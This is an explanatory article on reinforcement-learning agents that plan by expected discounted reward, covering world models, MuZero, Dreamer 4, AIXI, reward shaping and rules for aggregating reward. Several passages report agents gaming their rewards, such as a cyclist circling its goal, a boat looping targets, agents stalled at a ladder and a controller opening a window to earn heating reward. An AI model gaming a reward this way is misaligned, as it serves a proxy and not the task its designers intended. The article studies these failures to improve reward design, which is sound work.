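# Agents that choose actions by expected net reward over predicted futures

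## What does it mean to choose by expected net reward?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a chess program or a robot arm. Many agents have a world model, which predicts the situation and reward that will follow from an action, and they run candidate plans through it before acting. A reward is a number attached to one step, positive for a gain and negative for a loss. The agent weights each plan's predicted gains and losses by their probability, adds them up, and carries out the plan with the highest total. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, classes this as a case of the maximum expected utility principle, the standard rule for choice under uncertainty in decision theory.

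A world model can be a rule book, a set of physical equations or a neural network trained on recordings. *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026) gives the example of a robot pushing a block across a table. No exact formula describes the contact, but a model trained on demonstrations can predict where the block will end up, so the robot can use the model in place of a simulator.

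### The delivery example

Suppose an agent has to deliver a parcel by one of two routes. The short route costs 1 in fuel, and the parcel then either arrives early, with probability 0.8 and a reward of +10, or goes missing, with probability 0.2 and a reward of −15. The long route costs 2, and the parcel is certain to arrive on time, for a reward of +5.

The agent first proposes plans, in this case only two. For each plan, it predicts the paths that may follow. A path is one possible sequence of actions, states and rewards. The agent then scores each path by its return, which is its gains minus its losses.

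| Plan | Rewards along the path | Probability | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, parcel arrives | −1, then +10 | 0.8 | 9 |
| Short route, parcel lost | −1, then −15 | 0.2 | −16 |
| Long route | −2, then +5 | 1 | 3 |

Next the agent averages the returns of each plan's paths, weighting each return by its path's probability. The short route has an expected return of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−16) = 7.2 − 3.2 = 4. The long route has a single path, so its expected return is 3. The agent takes the short route because its expected return is higher.

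Each delivery by the short route returns either 9 or −16, never the expected 4. The margin between the two routes is fairly small. If the predicted chance of losing the parcel were 0.24 instead of 0.2, they would tie, so the choice depends on the model's probabilities as much as on the rewards.

An agent seems to need some way of trading off how good an outcome is against how probable it is, and the usual way is the weighted average. If the agent simply took the plan most likely to succeed, it would take the long route however large the prize for early arrival. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence* gives a more extreme example, in which an agent that only minimised its chance of injury in a car accident would never walk down a sidewalk, or even go to the ground floor of a building.

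### States, policies and values

The usual mathematical framework for such problems is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. "Markov" refers to the main simplifying assumption, stated in Daw's *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search*, that past states and actions affect the future only through the current state. A world model is the agent's estimate of the transition and reward functions. Often the agent cannot see the whole state. For example, a robot in a maze sees only what is in front of it and has to keep a running estimate of where it might be.

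A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. A plan can be either a policy or a fixed sequence of actions. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward. Once the delivery agent has set out on the short route and paid for the fuel, its state has a value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5. Adding the first reward gives −1 + 5 = 4, the same answer as before. The Bellman equation expresses this relationship, in which expected return equals the reward now plus the value of what comes next. It lets a planner stop partway along a path and use an estimate of value for the rest.

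Paths may be very long or have no end at all, so many agents discount. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step it lies in the future. The expected discounted return of a policy π from a state s is then

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ],

where r₀ is the reward of the coming step, r₁ that of the step after it, and E stands for the probability-weighted average over all the paths that π may lead to from s. With γ = 0.9 the short route scores −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5 and the long route −2 + 0.9 × 5 = 2.5. The ranking holds for any γ, since both routes bring 5 on average at the second step.

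Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in an older survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, say the discount factor γ can be read as an interest rate, the probability of living another step, or a mathematical trick that keeps an infinite sum finite. Discounting favours reaching a reward sooner. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

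A discounting agent's effective horizon measures roughly how far ahead it looks. It is the sum of the weights 1, γ, γ², …, which equals 1/(1−γ). For γ = 0.95 it is 20 steps, which Murphy translates into 2 seconds for a controller that acts every tenth of a second. Later rewards still count, since about 36% of the total weight lies beyond step 20. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses the term more strictly, for the number of steps after which everything later can change the return by no more than a chosen tolerance (on a scale where the weights add up to 1). With a tolerance of 1%, γ = 0.95 gives 90 steps.

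### Three choices the formula leaves open

The arithmetic is the same for a parcel robot and a chess program. They differ in three choices the designer makes: what counts as reward, how to combine rewards along a path and across possible futures, and how far ahead to look.

The first choice varies more than the word "reward" suggests. In the robot experiments of *LaLa-World* (2026), the planner scores a sequence of actions only by how close its predicted final state is to a goal image, ignoring what happens on the way. A chess program may receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 on every other move. The second choice, to sum and average, is a convention that a designer could replace. An agent that judged each plan by its worst path would send the parcel by the long route, whose worst path scores 3 rather than −16. The third choice can matter just as much. Kaelbling and colleagues describe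 a small environment in which a five-step horizon, a discounted sum and a long-run average each recommend a different first action.

### How real planners approximate the calculation

Listing every path is rarely feasible. Forward search follows every action and every possible next state to a set depth, and the work grows exponentially with that depth. With only 3 states and 2 actions, looking ten steps ahead produces about 60 million paths. Practical planners reduce this work in one of three ways.

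Monte Carlo tree search grows only the promising part of the tree. Each simulation starts from the current state and repeatedly takes the action with the highest average return so far, plus a bonus for actions with few tries. When it reaches a new state, it estimates the value of what follows and uses the result to update the averages along its path. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), combined this search with a model learned from play. It ran 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari games. The model predicted only the reward, the value and the likely choice of action, not the board or the screen. With these predictions, MuZero matched the superhuman play of AlphaZero, an earlier program that had the rules of the games built in.

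Tree search is awkward for robots because their actions are continuous quantities such as forces and angles, so the common method is to sample whole sequences of actions. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of sequences at random, scores each one in the model, keeps the best few, draws a new batch similar to those, and repeats. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports typical settings of 50 sequences per batch, 30 rounds, and 5 to 25 steps ahead. The agent then carries out only the first action or first few actions, observes the result, and plans again. Engineers call this replanning scheme model predictive control.

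A fixed sequence cannot react to what happens, though, so choosing among fixed sequences can lose reward. Murphy gives an example with two moves, each up or down. Moving down first guarantees a reward of 20. Moving up first leads to one of two states, with equal probability. In one state, moving up next earns 30 and moving down earns nothing; in the other, the rewards are reversed. Any fixed sequence that starts with up therefore has an expected reward of 15, so a planner that compares fixed sequences moves down first. A planner that accounts for being able to see the state before its second move goes up first and earns 30 every time. Replanning often reduces this weakness, but it does not help here because moving down first has already ruled out the better option.

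Sampling also uses the model heavily, with 30 rounds of 50 sequences requiring 1,500 imagined paths for a single decision. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trains the planner itself, the part that proposes and improves sequences. On navigation, reaching and object-handling tasks, the learned planner matched or beat the strongest existing planners. It used 9 imagined paths per decision, while the strongest competitor used 9,000.

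The remaining approach does the planning during training. The agent practises on imagined paths inside the model and learns a policy that it can later apply without search. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used this approach in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* to train Dreamer 4, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Its world model learned from recorded play, and its policy then improved using only imagined paths. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without practising in the game itself. Its discount factor was 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps. The imagined paths can be shorter than this because a learned value estimate covers the rewards beyond their end.

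*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this last approach background planning, and the other two decision-time planning. Decision-time planning is slow, but it can use the same model with a new reward function immediately. Background planning produces a trained policy that acts quickly but needs more training when the rewards change.

### Agents that do not predict

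All of these agents are model-based. A model-free agent learns from past reward without predicting the results of its actions. It keeps either a policy or a table of how much reward each action has produced, and updates it after each experience.

On the delivery job, a model-free agent would, after many trips, have figures close to 4 and 3 in its table and take the short route, just like the planner. The two agents behave differently when conditions change. Suppose the chance of losing a parcel on the short route rises to 0.3, and the planner's world model is updated to match. The planner recomputes 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × (−16) = 1.5 and switches routes before its next trip. The model-free agent has no world model to update, so it keeps taking the short route until enough lost parcels have lowered its stored figure below 3.

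Psychologists have found both patterns in rats. Daw describes experiments in which a rat learns to press a lever for food and the experimenters then make the food unwanted, for instance by feeding the rat until it is no longer hungry. Rats with extensive training keep pressing out of habit. In other conditions rats stop, which suggests that they choose by considering what the lever produces and how much they now want it. Daw adds that learning is easy for a model-based learner, because it tracks only single steps, but deciding is laborious, because it must put those steps together. For a model-free learner, learning is the laborious part and deciding is easy.

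Whether model-based or model-free learning works better depends on the task. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training with a model-free method on the game Ms. Pac-Man, the agent learned more slowly and levelled off at a much lower score. In Atari games, though, the trained MuZero played well even with hardly any search, by acting on its learned policy, and extra search stopped helping at around 100 simulations. Kim and Lee describe model-free learning as the dominant approach in practice. The distinction is also less sharp than the definitions suggest. Dreamer 4, for example, needs a world model during training but afterwards acts without simulating what comes next.

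### AIXI, the idealised limit

AIXI is a well-known idealised agent that follows this procedure with unlimited computing power. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) defines it in a single line. AIXI treats every computer program that could have produced its observations so far as a possible world, rather than starting with a world model. It gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so a program ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. After discarding programs that conflict with a new observation, AIXI computes the expected total reward up to the end of its lifetime, alternately averaging over what it may observe and maximising over what it could do in response. Its plans therefore react to events, as the better plan in Murphy's example does.

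AIXI is optimal in the sense that it maximises expected cumulative reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026). It can still do badly in a particular environment. Kim and Lee cite a proof that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, is guaranteed to end up less than 0.25 below the best achievable return in every environment, where returns range from 0 to 1. No machine can run AIXI, and a program could at most approach its choices with ever more computation. Hutter reports that one scaled-down approximation learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

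The ideal also leaves open what counts as reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from sums of reward to a much wider class of utility functions, while keeping the rest of the agent much the same. At this level of abstraction, the agent does not even need a world model. Kim and Lee built an agent that predicts the return of each action directly, without simulating the events that would produce it. They proved that in the long run it comes within any chosen margin of optimal if the correct predictor is among those it considers.

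## Does it matter whether reward measures how things are or how they change?

A designer can often reward the same quantity in two ways. A heating controller could receive a reward at each step for how comfortable the room is, or for how much more comfortable it has become since the previous step. The two rewards can lead to different choices, and the size of the difference depends largely on whether the agent discounts future rewards.

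Let U_t, the level, be how good the state is after t steps. At step t, a level reward gives the agent U_t, while a change reward gives it U_t − U_{t−1}.

### How changes add up

Without discounting, the change rewards over T steps come to

(U₁ − U₀) + (U₂ − U₁) + … + (U_T − U_{T−1}) = U_T − U₀.

When reward measures change, total reward is the last level minus the first, because every level in between is added once and subtracted once. All plans share the starting level U₀, so the agent ranks them only by their final level. In the example below, a patient's health starts at 0 and a planner compares two treatments over four days.

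| Treatment | Health on days 1 to 4 | Sum of levels | Sum of changes | Discounted sum of changes (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10, 10, 10, 4 | 34 | 4 | 5.63 |
| Slow | 0, 0, 0, 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.65 |

When reward measures change and isn't discounted, the planner picks the slow treatment, although that leaves the patient far worse off on three of the four days. An improvement adds the same reward whenever it comes, as long as it comes before the horizon. If the planner replans at every step and the horizon moves forward each time, it can put the improvement off indefinitely, even though every plan it follows ties for best.

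Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* lists the reward function of the driving simulator CARLA, in which every term measures a change. One term is −2 times the change in the share of the car that overlaps the sidewalk. A car that drives fully onto the sidewalk loses 2, and it gets the 2 back when it leaves. Without discounting, the length of time it spends there doesn't affect its total reward from this term.

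Discounting stops the cancellation from being complete. A level U_t enters the sum with weight γ^(t−1) when the agent reaches it, and leaves with weight γ^t one step later. What remains is γ^(t−1) − γ^t = (1−γ)γ^(t−1). Over an endless path with bounded levels, the discounted return is therefore

−U₀ + (1−γ) Σ γ^(t−1) U_t, with t running from 1 upward.

The weights (1−γ)γ^(t−1) add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of future levels minus the present level. Since U₀ and 1−γ are the same for every plan, the agent ranks plans exactly as it would under a discounted level reward. This also holds for expected returns, because expectation is linear.

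If the agent stops counting after T steps, nothing subtracts the last level, and the return becomes

−U₀ + (1−γ) Σ γ^(t−1) U_t + γ^(T−1) U_T, with t running from 1 to T−1.

With γ = 0.9, the last state gets nine times as much weight as the one before it, the same weight it would have if it lasted forever. In the example, discounting changes the choice to the fast treatment. But if the slow treatment ended at 9 instead of 5, it would again score higher, by 6.56 to 5.63. Choosing it would be sensible only if the patient's health on day 4 were permanent.

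### Reward as the relief of a need

The best-developed theory built on rewards that measure change comes from neuroscience. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes an animal's internal state as a list of quantities, such as glucose level and temperature, each with an ideal value (its set point). The animal's drive is its distance from the set points, and the reward of an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive. If an animal is 3 units short of food, a meal of 2 units cuts the drive from 3 to 1 and gives a reward of +2. If the animal is already at its set point, the same meal raises the drive from 0 to 2 and gives a reward of −2.

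Here the level is −D, so the formula above applies. Keramati and Gutkin obtain

discounted rewards = D₀ − (1−γ) × discounted drives,

which means that a path with the most reward is also a path with the least deviation. Their proof covers only paths that end at the set point. The drive there is zero, so the extra weight on the last state has nothing to act on.

The result requires discounting because the second term vanishes at γ = 1. An animal that starved for a week and then recovered would then earn the same total reward as one that went straight to the same final state. For example, suppose an animal with a drive of 3 will meet two events, one that lowers the drive by 2 and one that raises it by 2. Without discounting, its total reward is 0 in either order. With γ = 0.9, it earns 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 if relief comes first and −0.2 if relief comes second. Keramati and Gutkin predict that real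 animals will choose relief first.

They write that the result holds for any form of discounting, including hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight of a reward falls as one over the delay. Their proof uses only the exponential form γ^t. With other decreasing weights, the changes still add up to a penalty on drive at each step, but each penalty is weighted by the difference between two successive discount weights. These differences are proportional to the original weights only under exponential discounting. The weaker claim that time away from the set point reduces total discounted reward still holds.

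Keramati and Gutkin also offer the result as an explanation of why animals discount at all. The explanation seems to depend on reward being a change. An animal whose reward at each moment was −D would have reason to stay near its set point even without discounting.

Rewarding relief does not make an agent short-sighted, because an agent that sums discounted relief will accept an early loss if the later gain is large enough. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) gives the example of fever, in which moving body temperature away from its set point helps the immune system return to normal.

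In the original theory the internal state stays put when the animal does nothing, so an animal that reached its set point could stop acting for good. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, let the state drift by itself and let time run continuously. Reward is then the rate at which the drive falls. Integrating by parts gives

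V = d + ln(γ) × J,

where V is the discounted reward from now on, d the present drive and J the discounted drive from now on. Because ln(γ) is negative, the policy with the highest V has the lowest J. The path no longer has to end at the set point: the drive is bounded, so discounting shrinks its contribution at the far end to nothing. At γ = 1 the logarithm is zero and the link between reward and drive disappears, as in the step-by-step version.

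The equivalence fails if reward includes anything besides the change. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed bonus T for tasty food, regardless of how much the animal needs food. Their simulated animal then eats past its set point and stays above it. If the drive is the squared distance from the set point, adding T to the reward for each portion of size K has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K).

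### Counting only the gains

A designer who wants an agent to reach a distant goal may reward progress and forget to penalize retreat. Suppose the goal is three steps away, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and each step towards the goal earns +1 while steps away earn nothing. Walking to the goal earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Stepping forward and back forever earns 1/(1−γ²) = 5.26. The agent can do slightly better by walking until it is one step short of the goal and looping there, which earns 1 + 0.9 × 5.26 = 5.74. Reaching the goal would have to earn an extra 3.74 or more for the agent to prefer it to looping.

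Giving a reward of −1 for each step away removes the incentive to walk back and forth. That walk now earns 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − …, or about 0.53, well below 2.71.

Learning agents have found such loops many times. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) recount two well-known cases in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. In one from 1998, a simulated cyclist that earned reward for moving closer to its goal learned to circle the goal without reaching it. In the other, a boat in a racing game earned reward for hitting targets along the course and learned to circle, hitting the same ones repeatedly.

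*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, November 2026) reports a controlled comparison of model-free agents trained to cross a small grid through a gap in a wall or in a line of lava. Some agents received a bonus for reducing their straight-line distance to the goal and no penalty for increasing it. None of the 20 training runs with this bonus learned the task, and the trained agents went round in loops in almost every episode. Most runs learned when the bonus used the same distance but also penalized increases. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculated that a loop could earn about 2.0 in discounted bonus, roughly as much as reaching the goal, even though turning round made each circuit six actions long. A planner with an accurate model could find such a loop by calculation, without any training.

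A common fix is to reward each milestone only once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that this stops the bonus from accumulating but can still change which path the agent prefers. For instance, a large enough bonus for a milestone off the direct route makes a detour worthwhile.

### Potential-based shaping

There is a way to reward progress without changing which policy is best. Adding rewards to guide an agent is called reward shaping, and the standard safe form comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer picks a potential Φ, a number for each state that may express how close it is to the goal. Each step from a state s to a state s′ then earns, on top of the task's own reward,

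F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Because of the factor γ, each intermediate potential is added and subtracted with the same weight in the discounted sum. These terms cancel, so the extra reward over T steps is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). On an endless path with bounded potentials, the first term shrinks to zero. Every plan then gains the same −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of plans doesn't change.

In the three-step example, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal, so that it starts at −3.

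| Reward for each step | Walk to the goal | Step back and forth forever |
|---|---|---|
| +1 for approaching | 2.71 | 5.26 |
| +1 for approaching, −1 for retreating | 2.71 | 0.53 |
| γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | 3 | 3 |

Shaping pays the same for both, which leaves the decision to the task's own reward. The plain change reward, in the second row, consists of two parts:

U_t − U_{t−1} = (γU_t − U_{t−1}) + (1−γ)U_t.

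The bracketed term is a shaping term, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The preferences in a change reward come entirely from the remaining term, which is a small level reward.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other kind of addition is safe in every environment, so a designer who uses another kind has to know something about the environment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) stresses that the guarantee assumes a potential that stays fixed over time, whereas many current systems revise their guidance during training.

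States that end the task must also have zero potential, since otherwise the leftover γ^T Φ(s_T) would favour some endings over others. Ending the task therefore cancels the reward for earlier progress. Knox tested nine published reward functions for driving and found that seven of them give more reward to a drive that crashes halfway than to staying parked. In Knox's simplified version, four steps of progress earn +4 and the crash subtracts 1, for a total of 3, while the parked car gets 0. If the +4 came from a potential, the crash would cancel it and leave −1. A safe arrival would cancel it too, so the task needs a separate reward for arriving.

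The guarantee covers the best policy, and an agent that is still learning may behave differently. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava task, the potential was negative everywhere except at the end of an episode, so stepping into lava gave an immediate shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, this reward was about +0.5, compared with +0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Over a whole episode, the total shaping reward is the same whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so lava is never the best choice. Early in training, though, 53% of episodes ended in lava with a potential based on straight-line distance, compared with 23% without shaping. A potential based on the shortest walkable path raised deaths only to 29%, and those agents learned faster than agents without shaping.

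With shaping, a planner that looks only T steps ahead ranks plans by their task reward plus the leftover γ^T Φ(s_T), the discounted potential of the state where the plan stops. The potential then serves the same purpose as the value estimates that MuZero and Dreamer 4 use beyond the end of their imagined paths. Similarly, Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding shaping rewards to a model-free learner leads to the same updates as starting it with value estimates taken from the potential.

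### Paying for promising states

A state's value works well as a potential, where the agent is rewarded for changes in it, but badly as a reward given at every step. Suppose an agent is in a state from which it has an even chance of winning 10, so the state's value is 5. If the designer gives a reward of 5 for every step the agent spends there, the agent collects 15 by waiting three steps without winning anything, because the total counts the same expected success three times as if it were actual success.

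Marklund and colleagues show that even a little of this confusion can ruin a policy. Their example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability ε per step. It then reaches an intermediate state with reward −1, where it can stay or move on. Moving on leads to the goal, which gives a large reward M and returns the agent to the common state. The objective is to maximize average reward per step.

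With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer mistakenly assigns the intermediate state a reward of 5 because it leads to the goal. Staying there then appears to earn 5 per step, while going round appears to earn only 105/102, or about 1.03. The agent therefore stays, and its true average reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

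Marklund and colleagues' theorem generalises this to any reward that mixes the true reward with value, in the proportions 1−β and β. However small β is, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that is best under the mixed reward has an average true reward of −1. With the numbers above, a β of just over 2% is enough.

They prove the theorem only for this three-state example, but they expect trouble wherever the agent can rarely return to states with high reward and can easily remain in states that are promising but give little reward. The game Montezuma's Revenge meets both conditions. The player has to pass a ladder to fetch a key, and completing the level ends the game. An agent trained on a reward learned from human feedback stopped at the top of the ladder and stayed there.

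Learned rewards are prone to this because people judge a short clip of behaviour partly by what seems likely to follow it. The usual learning method assumes that they judge only the reward within the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose between single steps by reward plus future value, the method learns the value function, up to a constant. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

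People may instead judge how good each action is compared with the best one available. This quantity, called the advantage, equals the expected reward of the step plus γ times the value of the next state, minus the value of the present state. It is the true reward plus a shaping term whose potential is the state's value, so an agent that maximises it still finds the best policy. However, the learned advantage has to be accurate. Marklund and colleagues cite experiments by Knox and others in which agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

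### Change compared with what?

All the change rewards above compare the new state with the previous one. When the state also changes on its own, this comparison mixes the effect of an action with what would have happened anyway. An agent whose bodily state drifts, like the ones Laurencon and colleagues simulate, earns nothing for eating just enough to keep its hunger constant, although it would have become hungrier without the food.

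An alternative is to compare the new state with a forecast of what would have happened had the agent not acted, which an agent with a world model can compute. The result depends on when the agent makes the forecast. If it makes a single forecast at the outset, with levels B₁, B₂ and so on, every plan's total reward falls by the same amount, Σ γ^(t−1) B_t, so the plans again rank as they would under a level reward.

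This assumes that all plans run equally long. Knox notes that adding a constant to every reward is harmless only under that condition, and the same caution applies here. If the forecast is a steady decline, each step in which things stay level counts as a gain, so the agent has a reason to prolong the task. If reward instead compares each state with the previous one and decline is unavoidable, every further step brings negative reward, so the agent gains by ending the task early.

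Making a new forecast at every step credits each action with its own effect, but it allows a new kind of loop. Suppose a heating controller can also open a window, and the room is at the ideal temperature. With the window open, the room would lose 2 degrees per step unless the heater ran. If the controller opens the window and then keeps the heater on, the room stays as comfortable as before, but from the second step onward each step of heating earns +2 because the room would otherwise have cooled. With γ = 0.9, these rewards total 18, while leaving the window shut earns 0. Comparing each state with the previous one gives 0 in both cases. Under that comparison, the controller also gains nothing by letting the room cool and then warming it again, because it was already penalized for the cooling it reverses.

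## How does the way of adding up a path change the choice?

After a designer has decided what each step is worth, the agent still needs a summary rule to turn the rewards along a path into one number. The usual rule is the sum, often discounted, but an agent could also score a path by its average reward, its best step or its worst step. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares three fixed policies in a toy environment and shows that the best one depends on the rule, even though the rewards stay the same.

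The four paths below show the same effect with numbers. The last column is the reward-to-variability ratio, which divides the mean reward by the standard deviation of the rewards along the path. Investors call it the Sharpe ratio. Bold marks the highest score in each column.

| Path | Rewards | Sum | Discounted sum (γ = 0.5) | Mean | Maximum | Minimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 4, −1, 4, −1, 4 | **10** | 4.63 | 2 | 4 | −1 | 0.82 |
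| Quick | 5, 1 | 6 | **5.5** | **3** | 5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Peak | −4, 0, 10 | 6 | −1.5 | 2 | **10** | −4 | 0.34 |
| Steady | 2, 3, 2 | 7 | 4 | 2.33 | 3 | **2** | **4.95** |

### What each rule favours

If the agent sums the rewards, gains can make up for losses wherever they fall on the path, so it picks the long path despite its two losses. Summing suits quantities that accumulate, such as money or fuel. It works poorly when a single bad step matters in itself, because occasional high rewards can mask dangerous behaviour, as Tang and colleagues point out. Discounting still lets gains make up for losses, but it shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.5, the last 4 on the long path counts for only 0.25, so the agent picks the quick path.

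The mean does not reflect how long a path lasts. It suits tasks where the rate of reward matters, such as a machine's output per hour. But it also lets an agent offset a large loss by adding steps with smaller losses. After a single step with reward −10, the mean is −10. If the agent then loses 1 on each of nine more steps, the mean rises to −1.9, although the sum falls to −19.

When a path is scored by its maximum reward, only the best step counts. This suits a drug search, where a chemist needs only one good molecule. The agent therefore chooses the peak path despite its opening loss of 4, and would still choose it if that loss were 4,000.

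If an agent scores a path by its minimum reward, only the worst step counts. This suits a route through a computer network, where the slowest link limits the speed of the whole connection. The agent gains nothing by improving any other step, and after one disaster it has no reason to avoid further steps that are equally bad.

The reward-to-variability ratio favours steady gains, which many investors want. It does not depend on the scale of the rewards, so a path with rewards of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.02 would also score 4.95. It also has a problem when the mean is negative, because the agent then prefers more erratic losses. For example, a path with a mean of −8 and a standard deviation of 7 scores −1.14, and doubling the standard deviation raises the score to −0.57.

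Discounting needs care with some of these rules. Tang and colleagues' discounted minimum is the lowest of r₁, γr₂, γ²r₃ and so on. If every step earns 1 and γ = 0.9, a path of ten steps scores 0.39 and a path of twenty scores 0.14. The agent would therefore rather stop early, even though the later steps earn as much as the earlier ones.

### The rules applied to the delivery example

When outcomes are uncertain, the agent can apply the rule to each path and then average the scores, weighted by probability. On the short route of the delivery example, the rewards are −1 and +10 with probability 0.8, and −1 and −15 with probability 0.2. On the long route, they are −2 and +5.

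| Rule | Short route | Long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 | 3 | Short |
| Discounted sum (γ = 0.9) | 3.5 | 2.5 | Short |
| Mean | 2 | 1.5 | Short |
| Maximum | 7.8 | 5 | Short |
| Minimum | −3.8 | −2 | Long |
| Reward-to-variability ratio | 0.426 | 0.429 | Long, barely |

The best step of a failed delivery is the −1 for fuel, so the expected maximum of the short route is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7.8. This would not change if the reward for losing a parcel were −15,000. The expected minimum is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−15) = −3.8, and it would stay the same if the reward for early arrival were a thousand times as large. The mean leads to the same choice as the sum here only because every path has two steps.

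### Computing a rule one reward at a time

When a path's value is the sum of its rewards, a planner can use the Bellman equation instead of listing whole paths. Tang and colleagues show that many other ways of combining rewards have an equation of the same form.

Each rule has a starting value for an empty path, an update that includes one more reward r, and, if needed, a final calculation. For the discounted sum, the starting value is 0 and the update changes the running total s to r + γs. For the discounted maximum, the starting value is minus infinity and the update takes the larger of r and γm, where m is the maximum so far.

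The mean needs more than one number. Adding a reward of 10 to a path with a mean of 4 gives a different result for a short path than for a long one, so the agent has to carry both the number of steps and the sum, and divide at the end. The variance and the reward-to-variability ratio also need the sum of the squared rewards. For a successful delivery by the short route, the calculation starts from the end of the path:

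(0, 0, 0) → (1, 10, 100) → (2, 9, 101).

The three entries are the number of steps, the sum and the sum of squares. The mean is 9/2 = 4.5 and the variance is 101/2 − 4.5² = 30.25. The standard deviation is therefore 5.5, and the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation is 0.82.

Because the updates run backwards, the numbers attached to a state describe the path from that state onward, as an ordinary value does. If τ(s) stands for these numbers and ▷ for the update, a policy that earns r in state s and moves to s′ satisfies

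τ(s) = r ▷ τ(s′).

When the update is addition, this is the usual Bellman equation. Tang and colleagues prove that the equation has essentially one solution if the update always shrinks the difference between two sets of numbers by at least a fixed factor. The scheme doesn't cover every rule. For example, an agent can't compute the median exactly from a fixed-size set of running numbers.

The equation scores a given policy correctly when outcomes are certain, but finding the best policy is harder. Tang and colleagues' equation for the best policy assumes that one policy is best from every state, and when paths are scored by their mean reward, such a policy may not exist. Suppose an agent can finish with either a single reward of 4 or four rewards of 3. The single 4 has the higher mean on its own. But if the agent earned 0 on the step before, the means of the whole path are 2 with the single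 4 and 2.4 with the four 3s, so the four 3s are better. A planner that works backwards and keeps only the ending with the higher mean would wrongly discard the four 3s.

### What trained agents do under different rules

*Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues, 2020) compares learning from the sum of rewards along a path with learning from the largest single reward, using a small grid of gold mines. An agent had 11 moves. It could collect 27.5 in total along the bottom row, with no single reward above 6, or 26.8 along the top row, including one reward of 9. Across ten training runs each, the agent that learned from sums always took the bottom row, and the agent that learned from maxima always took the top row.

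They then applied the maximum to drug design, where each step is a simulated chemical reaction and the reward is a predicted quality of the product. Over 400,000 training steps, the best predicted score against one HIV target was 7.97 under the maximum and 7.89 under the sum. Against two others, the scores were 7.67 compared with 7.55, and 9.20 compared with 9.05. Both rules reached the same best score on a measure of general drug-likeness. The gains are small, but the maximum suits the task because a good molecule found halfway along a path is worth as much as one found at the end.

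Tang and colleagues tried a wider range of rules for combining rewards. In a 3-by-4 grid where each step carried a small penalty, the agent that used the discounted maximum ignored the penalties and took a shorter path to the goal. The discounted minimum made the agent cautious, and the mean led it to seek a high average reward per step. In a second environment, an agent crossed a windy area with higher rewards near the centre. With the maximum, it moved towards the high rewards, while with the minimum it moved more conservatively and consistently.

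They also trained agents on three simulated machines, with four runs for each rule. These experiments show most clearly how a plausible rule can fail:

| Rule | Lunar lander | One-legged hopper | Four-legged walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | Descends smoothly and saves fuel | Performs well on most measures | Walks steadily |
| Discounted maximum | Fires its engines hard and risks crashing | Lunges and loses its balance | Runs too fast and rolls over |
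| Minimum | Descends cautiously | Stops moving its joints and soon falls | Stays low and collapses |
| Discounted sum minus variance | Stays in the air and never lands | Moves steadily for slightly less reward | Walks steadily but not very well |

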